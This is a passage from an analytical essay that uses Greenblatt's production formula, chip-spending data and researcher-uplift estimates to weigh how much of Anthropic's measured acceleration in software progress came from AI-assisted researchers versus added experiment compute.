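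But Davidson acknowledges elsewhere in the article that growth in experiment compute may have sped up significantly. If it sped up by as much as Tadepalli's argument implies, even the extreme view would predict Anthropic's acceleration. The report would then be much weaker evidence about whether AI can speed up research without more chips.

Data on Anthropic's chips could settle whether this happened. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to let them monitor measures such as the allocation of compute. If the evaluators could see how much compute went to experiments before and after AI sped up the researchers, they could check whether that compute began to grow faster and whether it kept pace with labour.

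## Which assumptions does the result depend on?

To derive AI's share, Tadepalli assumes that each chip costs the same however many Anthropic uses, that the company adjusts quickly, and that Greenblatt's exponents are about right. Tadepalli also considers what happens if these assumptions fail. According to Barlark's machine-written summary, AI's share would reach 80% only if extra compute became much more expensive, Anthropic barely responded to its faster researchers, or labour mattered far more than compute.

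The arithmetic in these replies mostly holds up when checked with Greenblatt's formula. However, the replies show only that AI's share is unlikely to be as high as 80%, while the post opens by claiming it is below 50%. Much smaller changes to the assumptions would overturn that claim.

### Two readings of the 80%

Tadepalli's split of 44% for AI and 36% for R&D compute treats METR's 80% as the joint contribution of AI and the compute that Anthropic added because of AI. Under this assumption, AI could be credited with the full 80% only if Anthropic had added no compute in response to its faster researchers. If AI were credited with 80% of the joint contribution, it would have caused 64% of the total.

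But the conditions that Barlark reports for AI to reach 80% allow Anthropic to add some compute. They fit Greenblatt's formula only if the 80% is a share of the joint part. Reaching that share would confirm METR's guess if METR meant that AI alone caused 80% of the acceleration and extra R&D compute caused the other 20%. But then the joint part is the whole acceleration, and Greenblatt's exponents give AI 55% of it from the start. If Barlark reports the figures correctly, the post calculates AI's share differently in its headline and its replies.

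Under the accounting behind the headline, AI's share of the total exceeds half once AI is credited with more than 62.5% of the joint part. An objection can therefore overturn the headline even if it supports crediting AI with well under 80% of that part.

METR's guess concerns Anthropic's overall pace, while Greenblatt's formula covers only software progress. This difference doesn't change AI's share of the extra progress if training compute kept growing at its usual rate, because all the extra progress then came from better software.

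### If extra chips cost more

The marginal cost of compute is what one more unit of R&D compute costs the lab, including the value of whatever else those chips could have done. Suppose this cost is proportional to *C*^η, where *C* is R&D compute and η (eta) measures how steeply the cost rises. When R&D compute doubles, the marginal cost stays the same if η is 0, doubles if η is 1, and quadruples if η is 2.

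The condition for the best amount of R&D compute then becomes:

0.45 × *v* × (*L* / *C*)^0.55 = *p* × *C*^η

Moving all the powers of *C* to one side shows that *C*^(0.55 + η) must grow in proportion to *L*^0.55. So when AI multiplies labour by *K*, the lab does best to multiply its R&D compute by *K*^*x*, where

*x* = 0.55 / (0.55 + η)

Software progress then speeds up by *K*^0.55 × *K*^(0.45*x*). Measured in logarithms, AI's share of the joint part is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45*x*), which simplifies to (0.55 + η) / (1 + η).

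The table shows the results when AI doubles labour. The last column assumes that AI and R&D compute together caused 80% of the acceleration.

| η | Marginal cost when R&D compute doubles | Best amount of R&D compute | AI's share of the joint part | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 2.00× | 55% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 1.15× | 1.66× | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2× | 1.28× | 77.5% | 62% |
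| 1.25 | 2.38× | 1.24× | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 4× | 1.16× | 85% | 68% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The formula gives a similar threshold of 2.38-fold. But AI's share of the whole acceleration reaches half when the marginal cost rises by only 15% per doubling.

How steep the curve is depends on where the chips come from. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. A price rise that Anthropic would have faced anyway doesn't change AI's share, because by Greenblatt's formula a 30% higher price reduces the best amount of R&D compute by about 38% whether or not AI is helping the researchers. The relevant price rise is the part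 caused by Anthropic wanting more chips than it would have without AI.

Anthropic's deal to rent the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI is more direct evidence. The deal costs up to $15 billion a year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The size of any premium is unknown, but if the chips that completed a doubling cost 50% more than the chips before them, AI's share would be about 72% of the joint part and 57% of the whole.

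On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI together used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by the same Epoch AI estimate. A company with a fairly small share of a market can usually buy more without raising the price much, at least if it can wait for delivery. Money is probably not the main limit either. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

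Anthropic can also divert chips from serving customers, but chips are becoming more valuable in that use. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to process them. A sensible lab would give up its least profitable customer requests first, so each additional chip it diverted would cost it more in lost profit.

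Anthropic also couldn't double all of its research compute by reassigning the chips that serve customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year. If customers used a third of the chips and research used the rest, cutting off every customer would increase research compute by only half. Doubling the compute for experiments alone would be easier, since chips could also come from large training runs.

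This evidence makes a cost increase of 15% per doubling easy to believe. A 2.4-fold increase would be surprising for a company with a year to find chips, but not for one that needed them next month. Rising costs therefore leave compute with a substantial share of the credit for the speedup, but make it doubtful that AI's share is below half.

### If Anthropic reacted slowly

Even if more chips were worth their price, Anthropic might not have moved them to experiments in time. The same formula gives AI's share in this case, but *x* now measures how much of the best adjustment the company had made. If the price is constant, *x* is 1 for a lab that has fully adjusted and 0 for one that has not started. AI's share of the joint part reaches 80% when *x* falls to about 0.31, which matches the "less than a third" that Barlark attributes to Tadepalli.

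If AI had doubled researchers' output, *x* = 0.31 would mean that Anthropic increased its R&D compute by only 24% instead of doubling it. Tadepalli thinks such a small increase is implausible after a full year, and would reportedly be "shocked" if frontier labs did not reconsider every month how they divide their compute.

A lab can reconsider every month and still lag behind, because the best amount of compute keeps changing. Suppose AI's uplift grew by the same percentage each month for a year, and Anthropic's R&D compute always matched the uplift of some months earlier. The company would have to be just over eight months behind to end the year only 31% of the way to the best amount. That does seem slow for a business that depends on chips.

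However, AI's help may have arrived late in the year, since other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica notes. If nearly all the growth in uplift came in the final six months, a delay of about four months would raise AI's share of the joint part to 80%. A delay of less than two months would raise AI's share of the whole acceleration above half, since that only requires *x* to fall below 0.73.

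New chips often take a few months to come into use. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it, although Epoch AI notes that this had fallen to weeks by late 2025. The extra capacity that Anthropic ordered from Amazon and Google in April 2026 will arrive over several years, but there is no such wait for chips Anthropic already has.

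This makes slow adjustment hard to separate from rising costs. Anthropic could get more compute for experiments quickly by taking it from paying customers or renting it at a premium, or more cheaply by ordering it and waiting. A lab that waited would look slow to adjust, but it might have judged correctly that the faster options cost too much. Its marginal cost of compute may climb much more steeply over a few months than over a year or two.

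### What spending reveals about the exponents

Even if prices are constant and adjustment is instant, AI's share depends on the exponent for labour. A lab's budget can help us estimate that exponent. If an extra dollar spent on researchers would produce more progress than an extra dollar spent on compute, the lab should spend more on researchers until an extra dollar produces the same progress on either.

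Under Greenblatt's formula, 1% more labour adds about 0.55% to the pace of progress, and 1% more compute adds about 0.45%. A lab that spent equal amounts on the two would gain by moving some money to labour. It should stop moving money when

spending on labour / spending on R&D compute = 0.55 / 0.45

If the lab divides its spending optimally and can buy as much of each input as it wants at the market price, the share it spends on each input equals that input's exponent.

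Barlark reports that Tadepalli applies this reasoning to Epoch AI's estimates, in which staff cost less than R&D compute. That would put labour's exponent below 0.5 and AI's share of the total acceleration below 40%. For instance, if staff cost half as much as R&D compute, labour's exponent would be one third, and AI would have caused about 27% of the acceleration.

Tadepalli also considers whether a 90–10 split in favour of labour could support METR's figure. With constant prices, that split would give AI 90% of the joint part and 72% of the whole. (An 80–20 split would already give AI 80% of the joint part.) Tadepalli rejects the 90–10 split as implausible because a lab with that split should spend nine times as much on research staff as on R&D compute.

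Anthropic's accounts make that very hard to believe. Downing reports that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, or more than $4.4 billion, went to R&D. If all of that paid for experiments, research staff would have had to cost nine times as much, about $40 billion in six months. Epoch AI put Anthropic's revenue in May at nearly $45 billion a year, which is about $22.5 billion per half-year. The R&D total presumably includes large training runs as well as experiments. But even if experiments took only a quarter of it, research staff would have had to cost about $10 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill.

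The same test is less decisive for the 70–30 split, which Greenblatt also finds somewhat plausible. That split would require staff to cost 2.3 times as much as experiments. If experiments used a quarter of R&D compute, staff would have to cost about $2.6 billion over six months, which is large but not absurd. If experiments used nearly all of it, staff would have to cost about $10 billion, and a 70–30 split would look unlikely too.

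Spending shares can also understate how much labour matters. If Anthropic would hire many more good researchers at current pay but can't find them, the ones it has are worth more to the company than it pays them. Labs also pay researchers partly in equity, whose cost is hard to measure. Greenblatt's formula includes AI agents that write code in labour, but they run on chips, so a company's accounts may record their cost as R&D compute.

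Rising chip prices bias the comparison in the other direction, making spending understate how much compute matters. If the latest chips cost more than earlier ones, the lab's total spending reflects the average price, but its decision to buy more reflects what compute is worth to it at the higher price. These biases may not cancel out, and the budget evidence is more useful for ruling out extreme exponents than for choosing between 0.45 and 0.6.

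Inferring the exponents from a lab's budget also assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, under which the shares of the budget that go to wages and compute stay the same whatever happens to wages and chip prices. But Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that compute became far cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024, while the share of labs' spending that went to wages fell.

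### If researchers cannot do without experiments

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing lab will use σ% more compute per researcher. Suppose wages double relative to chip prices. With σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the lab uses twice as much compute per researcher, so it still spends the same share of its budget on each. With σ = 0.5 it uses only about 1.4 times as much, and with σ = 0 it doesn't change the ratio. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

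The objection about rising costs is weaker if researchers and chips are complements. When AI makes researchers faster and the number of chips stays the same, each extra experiment then becomes more valuable than under Greenblatt's formula. The lab will therefore pay more for chips, and if it doesn't, its faster researchers will achieve less.

An alternative to Greenblatt's formula is 1 / (0.55 / labour + 0.45 / R&D compute), which has σ = 0.5. If AI doubles labour, and the marginal cost of compute quadruples each time compute doubles, the lab's best choice under this formula is to add 26% more compute, compared with 16% under Greenblatt's. AI then gets 70% of the joint credit if labour is counted first and 79% if it is counted last, which averages just under 75%. Greenblatt's formula would give it 85%.

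This agrees with Barlark's report that, in Tadepalli's calculation, complements keep AI's share below 75% even when the cost quadruples. But 75% of the joint part is 60% of the whole acceleration. Complements therefore make METR's 80% harder to defend, but they don't bring AI's share below half when the cost quadruples.

The post bases its suspicion that labour and compute are complements on comments from Anthropic's staff. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, and another described running many more experiments at once. These comments suggest that faster coding leads researchers to use more compute, but they don't show whether σ is high or low, because a lab with constant chip prices would increase its experiments in step with its researchers' output in either case. According to Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt leans towards the Cobb-Douglas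 form.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. They examined how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their baseline model gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute appeared to be strong substitutes.

They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Its inputs are researchers and the number of these experiments a lab can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, then scaled up to allow for what the lab can learn from smaller tests. Computation had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so much that the cost of one near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. Labs had still shifted spending away from wages, as they would if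 they could not easily do without these experiments. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

The contradiction matters for Anthropic. If σ is 2.58, AI's share of the joint part rises quickly with the cost of chips. When AI doubles labour and the marginal cost rises by 41% per doubling, that share is 80–84%, compared with 70% under Greenblatt's formula. If the near-frontier version is right, faster researchers can do little without more experiments. Because training runs keep growing, R&D compute would have to grow just as fast to keep the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

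Neither estimate is strong enough to decide between these pictures. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs were a small part of OpenAI's spending that year, which suggests a very different ratio. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that their near-frontier estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

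The assumption causes a further problem for that estimate. When the regression holds training compute fixed, it fixes research compute too, which is always a third of the same number. The estimate can then reflect only how headcount moved with wages and chip prices, not how labs adjusted their experiments. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff as well as researchers.

Later work leaves the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of experiment compute as one of several bottlenecks that could weaken the effect of better AI on research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute and labour are strong complements, but leaves to future research how a lab should divide its compute among all its uses. Epoch AI's newsletter also lists the strength of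 compute bottlenecks among the big open problems about software progress.

### Several small departures at once

Several of the objections could be partly true together, so Tadepalli's result is less robust than it looks when they are considered one at a time. If *a* is labour's exponent and compute's is 1 − *a*, AI's share of the joint part is (*a* + η) / (1 + η). With Greenblatt's alternative labour exponent of 0.7, the marginal cost has to rise by only 41% per doubling (η = 0.5) for AI to reach 80% of the joint part.

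A moderate delay in adjusting has a similar effect, and none of these departures from the assumptions is extreme. With the exponent still at 0.55 and the cost again rising by 41% per doubling, AI would get about 80% of the joint part, or 64% of the whole, if Anthropic had made 60% of the adjustment that was best at those prices.

The lower the exponent for labour, the more the marginal cost could rise per doubling before AI accounted for more than half of the whole acceleration. The spending estimates support lower exponents. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the cost could rise by up to 26% per doubling. With an exponent of 0.3 for labour, the lowest that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, it could rise by up to 82%.

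## Did Anthropic's R&D compute grow faster than before?

If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's records should show that its R&D compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. Anthropic was already adding chips rapidly in 2024 and 2025, and those chips contributed to its earlier pace of development, so extra experiments can explain an acceleration only if compute growth also sped up.

### Why ordinary growth is not enough

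To follow a lab over several years, Greenblatt's formula needs a term for the rising difficulty of finding improvements:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45 / difficulty

Difficulty is how much research the next improvement takes. Suppose labour doubles every year and R&D compute quadruples. The top of the fraction then grows by 2^0.55 × 4^0.45, or about 2.7 times a year. If difficulty also grows 2.7 times a year, the pace stays constant, and the new chips only keep the lab from slowing down.

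If R&D compute grows eightfold in one year instead of fourfold, while labour keeps doubling, the top of the fraction grows about 3.7 times and the pace is 1.37 times as fast by the end of the year. A lab that doubled its experiments overnight would speed up by the same factor, because in both cases it has twice the R&D compute that its old trend would have given it.

The faster pace is also hard to sustain. A lab moving at twice its old pace uses up two years' worth of easy improvements in one, so difficulty rises by a factor of about 7.5 in that year instead of 2.7. Labour and R&D compute together must then grow by the same factor of 7.5 each year to hold the new pace. One big purchase of chips would speed up progress only briefly.

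The difficulty of AI progress might also have risen more slowly than usual. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because progress had become easier, and gives the gains from reinforcement learning as an example. A new method can make easy improvements available, which speeds up progress even if labour and compute grow as they did before. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up alone therefore doesn't show that R&D compute or labour grew faster than its old trend.

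The formula does show how much extra compute Tadepalli's argument requires. In the headline calculation, R&D compute accounts for 36% of the acceleration. If software progress is now 2.5 times as fast as before, R&D compute must have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.4. To do that, it had to end the year at 2.1 times its old trend. A lab whose R&D compute used to quadruple every year would have needed more than eightfold growth that year, and even more if improvements also became harder to find.

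### Total compute: spending and chips give different answers

Anthropic's total compute is easier to estimate than the part it uses for research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses press reports of $2.5 billion in compute spending in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025.

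| Period | Compute spending | Average per quarter | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.11 billion | |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $0.63 billion | 5.8× |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $1.7 billion | 2.7× |
| July–September 2026 | nearly $10 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 4.8× |

Spending has clearly grown faster since 2025 than it did between 2024 and 2025, but the difference is smaller when the comparison starts in 2023. The 2.7-fold figure best matches METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025. After a year of 4.8-fold growth, spending is about 1.8 times higher than it would have been on that trend. From 2023 to 2025, spending grew about fourfold a year, and it is now only 1.2 times higher than it would have been at that rate. If R&D compute had followed total spending, it would have raised the pace of software progress by about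 30% relative to the 2.7-fold trend and 10% relative to the fourfold trend.

Chip counts are less favourable to Tadepalli's argument. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had computing capacity equivalent to 209,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million at the end of 2025. That is a 5.7-fold increase over a year that mostly came before the acceleration METR estimated.

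Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that Anthropic would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 1.4, a 3.6- to 4.3-fold increase in power. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so when OpenAI tripled its power in a year, its computing capacity grew about fourfold. With a similar gain, Anthropic's computing capacity would grow 4.8- to 5.7-fold in 2026, which is no faster than in 2025.

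Chip prices explain part of the disagreement. A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Rental prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026. A company's computing capacity grows faster than its spending when chips get cheaper, and more slowly when they get more expensive. Spending figures therefore understate Anthropic's earlier compute growth and overstate its recent growth, which exaggerates any acceleration.

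The chip estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI worked out the 2024 figure from spending, but based the 2025 figure mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that estimated Anthropic's capacity. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. The 90% intervals run from 145,000 to 298,000 for 2024 and from 842,000 to 1.72 million for 2025. Comparing opposite ends of these intervals gives growth ranging from just under threefold to nearly twelvefold.

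### Chips that arrived in late 2025

Calendar years also match METR's periods poorly, because its acceleration period begins in October. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at a Project Rainier campus in Indiana. These were equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, or about 40% of Anthropic's estimated total.

If many of these chips came into use in the last months of the year, R&D compute could have jumped just as METR's second period began. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's growth in 2025 may have come mostly towards the end of the year. A jump then would also fit METR's view that factors other than AI probably played the larger role in late 2025.

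It would not fit Tadepalli's explanation as well, because a company has to plan a campus of that size long before the chips arrive. Anthropic is very unlikely to have ordered it in response to the help AI was giving its researchers in October 2025. In the 44–36–20 split, these chips would count toward the 20% for other causes. R&D compute would still have mattered, perhaps a great deal, but not through the incentive that the post describes.

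Most of the deals Anthropic has announced since then are too recent to explain anything METR measured before it finished its work in October 2026. According to Podcast Digest, the agreement with Google and Broadcom covers 5 gigawatts of Google's chips starting in 2027, and one with Amazon covers up to another 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI reports a target of 1 gigawatt from the Amazon deal for 2026. Hutcheson describes a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. The lenders are releasing the money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

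The xAI deal is different because the Colossus 1 data centre already existed. It holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But Podcast Digest's notes describe the partnership as capacity for consumers and "prosumers", people who pay for heavier personal use. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026. At the xAI deal's full rate of $3.75 billion a quarter, it would account for roughly half of the increase in spending by the third quarter. Much of the recent growth in spending may therefore have gone to serving customers.

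### How much went to research?

Customers were competing with research for chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, citing the company's filing for its planned share sale. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.5 billion. On a half-year comparison, revenue grew about sevenfold while compute spending grew only 2.6-fold, so one might expect research to have lost out to customers.

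Surprisingly, R&D's share of Anthropic's compute seems to have grown. Epoch AI estimates that third-party cloud platforms such as Amazon's brought in 20–25% of the revenue from running Claude in 2025 and used about 10% of Anthropic's compute. If compute use was proportional to revenue, serving all customers took 40–50% of the company's compute that year. Downing found in the same filing that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026.

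These shares imply that Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion to $2 billion per half-year in 2025 on compute not used to serve customers, and at least $6 billion in the first half of 2026. That is roughly a threefold increase or more over the nine months between the midpoints of the two periods, or between four- and fivefold per year. Total compute spending grew somewhat more slowly over the same months.

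This is the best public evidence that research got more than its usual share of the new chips, but it isn't strong. The 2025 shares come from press reports and a chain of rough estimates, while the 2026 shares come from audited-style accounts that may divide compute between research and customers differently. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending into R&D compute and everything else also relies on press reports of the company's own projections for 2025. Compute that doesn't serve customers includes large training runs and AI agents as well as experiments.

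The comparison also doesn't show how fast research spending was growing before. Growth of four- to fivefold a year would be an acceleration if Anthropic's research compute had previously been tripling each year, but not if it had been growing as quickly as the chip estimates for 2025 suggest.

The flexibility that Krishna Rao, the finance chief, has described would let Anthropic move chips quickly to research. It would equally let the company move them to serving paying customers when demand jumps, and Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in three months in early 2026.

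Anthropic's own figures don't show which way allocation was changing either, because they cover a single week in July. Anthropic calls them a "snapshot" and expects them to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

### What researchers noticed

Some of the most direct evidence comes from METR's interviews with the people who run the experiments. According to Barlark, one researcher described running many more experiments at once and credited "claudification", apparently the spread of Claude into everyday work. Another was "no longer bottlenecked on code" and named ideas and compute as the remaining bottlenecks.

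Running more experiments usually takes more chips, but researchers could have made each experiment smaller or used chips that previously sat idle while someone finished writing the next piece of code. Idle time is common in experimental work, so a lab with fast AI programmers might run noticeably more experiments on the same hardware.

The remark about bottlenecks supports the idea that extra compute would be valuable, but it is also awkward for Tadepalli. In the post's model, a lab that has fully adjusted to AI has the same ratio of effective labour to compute as before, so its researchers should be no shorter of chips than they used to be. If they now feel short of compute because AI has removed the delay in coding, labour has probably grown faster than R&D compute. The remark would then be evidence that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy chips but had not yet bought enough.

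A few comments aren't enough to establish how large the gap was. Researchers at a lab may always want more chips, and the person who made the remark may work in an area where experiments are unusually large. Still, the interviews fit a partial adjustment better than either extreme. In a partial adjustment, experiments grow faster than before but more slowly than researchers' ability to think them up and code them.

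### Davidson's claim and METR's finding

Davidson stated the opposite view most plainly in a footnote to the version of the article posted on LessWrong on 12 November: "Compute growth hasn't accelerated, only labour." The footnote gives no figures. The version dated 18 November says that experiment compute may have sped up, which suggests that Davidson was not very confident in the footnote's claim.

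The claim may be a broad reading of METR's finding on training compute. Mowshowitz quotes a list of METR's data that includes training compute but not compute for experiments.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that training runs may take only a small part of its compute. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high.

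In theory, an H100 can perform almost 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, they could have performed 10^26 operations in about twelve hours at full speed. Real training runs are much less efficient, but even at a fifth of full speed, the fleet would have needed only two and a half days. Ten training runs of that size would have taken less than a month, and the fleet kept growing through 2026.

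That would leave most of the fleet's time for other work. METR's finding even slightly supports Tadepalli's argument. If Anthropic's total compute did grow faster than before, and its training runs did not, the additional chips must have gone to something else. They may have gone to experiments, but they may also have gone to serving customers or running AI agents.

Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because compute can matter more for finding better algorithms than as a direct input to the finished model, which is close to Tadepalli's view. Neither statement shows that R&D compute began to grow faster in October 2025, since compute could be the most important resource even if it had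 been growing at a constant rate for years.

Anthropic's formal safety policy weakly supports Davidson's view. Cotra explains that its threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned investors that the company "may imminently meet" this threshold.

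Anthropic knows how its R&D compute has grown. If that growth had sped up enough to explain most of the acceleration, the company would have had good reason to tell investors that the threshold was still some way off. But "plausibly" is a weak claim, and a company warning investors about risks has reason to err on the side of caution. The statement would be reasonable even if extra experiments had produced a third of the acceleration.

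### Chips that do the researchers' work

AI agents complicate the measurement, because they count as labour in Greenblatt's formula but run on chips. An analyst who treats AI's help as labour and all of a company's research chips as compute counts the agents' chips twice.

The July snapshot gives a rough idea of how large the error might be. Anthropic reported that 12% of its R&D compute went to AI-driven research. Suppose all of that compute ran the agents, though the phrase could also cover experiments that agents started, which would count toward compute's contribution. Suppose also that agents had used almost no compute a year earlier, and that total R&D compute ended the year at 2.1 times its old trend, just enough to give compute 36% of the acceleration. Excluding the agents' 12% would leave compute at only 1.85 times the trend and lower its share of the acceleration to 30%.

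That is a modest correction, but agents were becoming more capable and more numerous. If they had taken 40% of R&D compute, the compute left for experiments would be at 1.26 times its old trend and would explain only about 11% of the acceleration. A lab's research compute could therefore double relative to trend without its experiments growing much faster than before. A chip running an agent that writes code can't test that code at the same time, so using more AI labour means giving up some experiments.

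Rao's description is helpful here because it separates speeding up Anthropic's own work from developing models more cleanly than Dean and Larsen's proposal does. The proposal's internal inference category includes coding agents and safety evaluations, but also a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, which are part of training. For the public summary, the proposal combines all compute that makes models more capable, including experiments, data generation, training runs and agents. In the proposal's invented example, this combined category takes 64% of the company's compute.

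Even if a lab published such a summary every month, it might not answer Tadepalli's question, because a rise from 64% to 70% might come entirely from agents. The detailed logs behind the summary would be much more useful. Dean and Larsen want companies to record each job's type, who started it, which chips it used and for how long, so an auditor could separate agents from experiments.

### The figures that would decide it

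An auditor would need to know how much compute Anthropic used for experiments in March 2024, October 2025 and October 2026. The first two figures would give the old growth rate, and the last two would give the new one. The figures should leave out large training runs, customers' requests, agents and idle chips. They should also measure computation rather than spending, so that changes in chip prices do not look like changes in the number of experiments.

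If we again assume that software progress became 2.5 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula converts the result into a share of the acceleration as follows.

| Experiment compute in October 2026, relative to its old trend | Effect on the pace | Share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | none | 0% |
| 1.5× | 1.20× | 20% |
| 2.1× | 1.40× | 36% |
| 3× | 1.64× | 54% |

If METR meant that AI alone caused 80% of the acceleration, only 20% is left for everything else, so experiment compute cannot have been much more than 1.5 times its old trend. If it was 2.1 times the trend, Tadepalli's figure of 36% for compute would be right. If it only kept to the trend, it would have contributed nothing to the acceleration, even if Anthropic had bought many more chips for experiments.

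Monthly figures would be better still, because Anthropic could have passed 2.1 times the trend for reasons unrelated to AI. If experiment compute jumped in late 2025, when Project Rainier's chips were arriving, and then returned to its usual growth, the cause was probably an order Anthropic had placed long before. If experiment compute instead rose above the trend during 2026, a few weeks or months after AI's help to researchers increased, the timing would support Tadepalli's explanation. To check that timing, the auditor would also need a monthly measure of how much AI was speeding up the researchers.

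## Do measurements of researcher productivity leave room for compute?

Anthropic's compute records are private, but we can estimate indirectly what extra experiments contributed. If we know how much faster software progress has become and how much AI has sped up the researchers, we can use Greenblatt's formula to calculate how much of the acceleration comes from faster researchers. The rest must come from additional R&D compute or some other cause.

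### From uplift to compute

Let *a* be the acceleration of software progress and *K* the researcher uplift. If the lab responds by multiplying its R&D compute by *K*^*x*, relative to the old trend, then

*K*^(0.55 + 0.45*x*) = *a*

As before, *x* is 0 if R&D compute stayed on its old trend and 1 if it rose in step with labour. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (ln *a* / ln *K* − 0.55) / 0.45

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows how much uplift each acceleration requires.

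| Acceleration of software progress | Uplift needed if compute stays on trend (*x* = 0) | Uplift needed if *x* = 0.5 | Uplift needed if compute keeps pace (*x* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5× | 2.4× | 2× |
| 2.5× | 5.3× | 3.3× | 2.5× |
| 3× | 7.4× | 4.1× | 3× |

Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. If AI has made researchers twice as fast, that speedup accounts for a factor of 1.46, and something else must account for the remaining factor of 1.71. If AI has made them six times as fast, that could explain the whole acceleration without extra chips. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore stronger if AI has sped researchers up less.

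We can even calculate AI's share without knowing anything about compute. Measured in logarithms, faster researchers contribute 0.55 × ln *K* out of a total of ln *a*, so AI's share of the whole acceleration is

0.55 × ln *K* / ln *a*

With *a* = 2.5, this share reaches 50% at an uplift of 2.3 and 80% at an uplift of 3.8. Most measurements of researcher uplift are uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction, so they are too imprecise to distinguish Tadepalli's "less than half" from METR's 80%.

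### Eight times as much code

The most careful public estimate for Anthropic starts from the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the July note, Kwa asked what this increase implies about research as a whole.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumed that it took half of researchers' time before AI, and that research output is proportional to the square root of coding output times the square root of everything else. If AI multiplies coding output by 8 and helps with nothing else, the overall uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

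The uplift Kwa calculated depends little on whether code can substitute for other work, such as thinking of ideas and interpreting results. It is 2.75 if code is a poor substitute and 2.91 if it is a good one. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who can write it faster will spend less time on it and more on the work that is slowing them down. To merge eight times as much code in less time, they must be writing it about 23 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, so they need to write it only about five times as fast.

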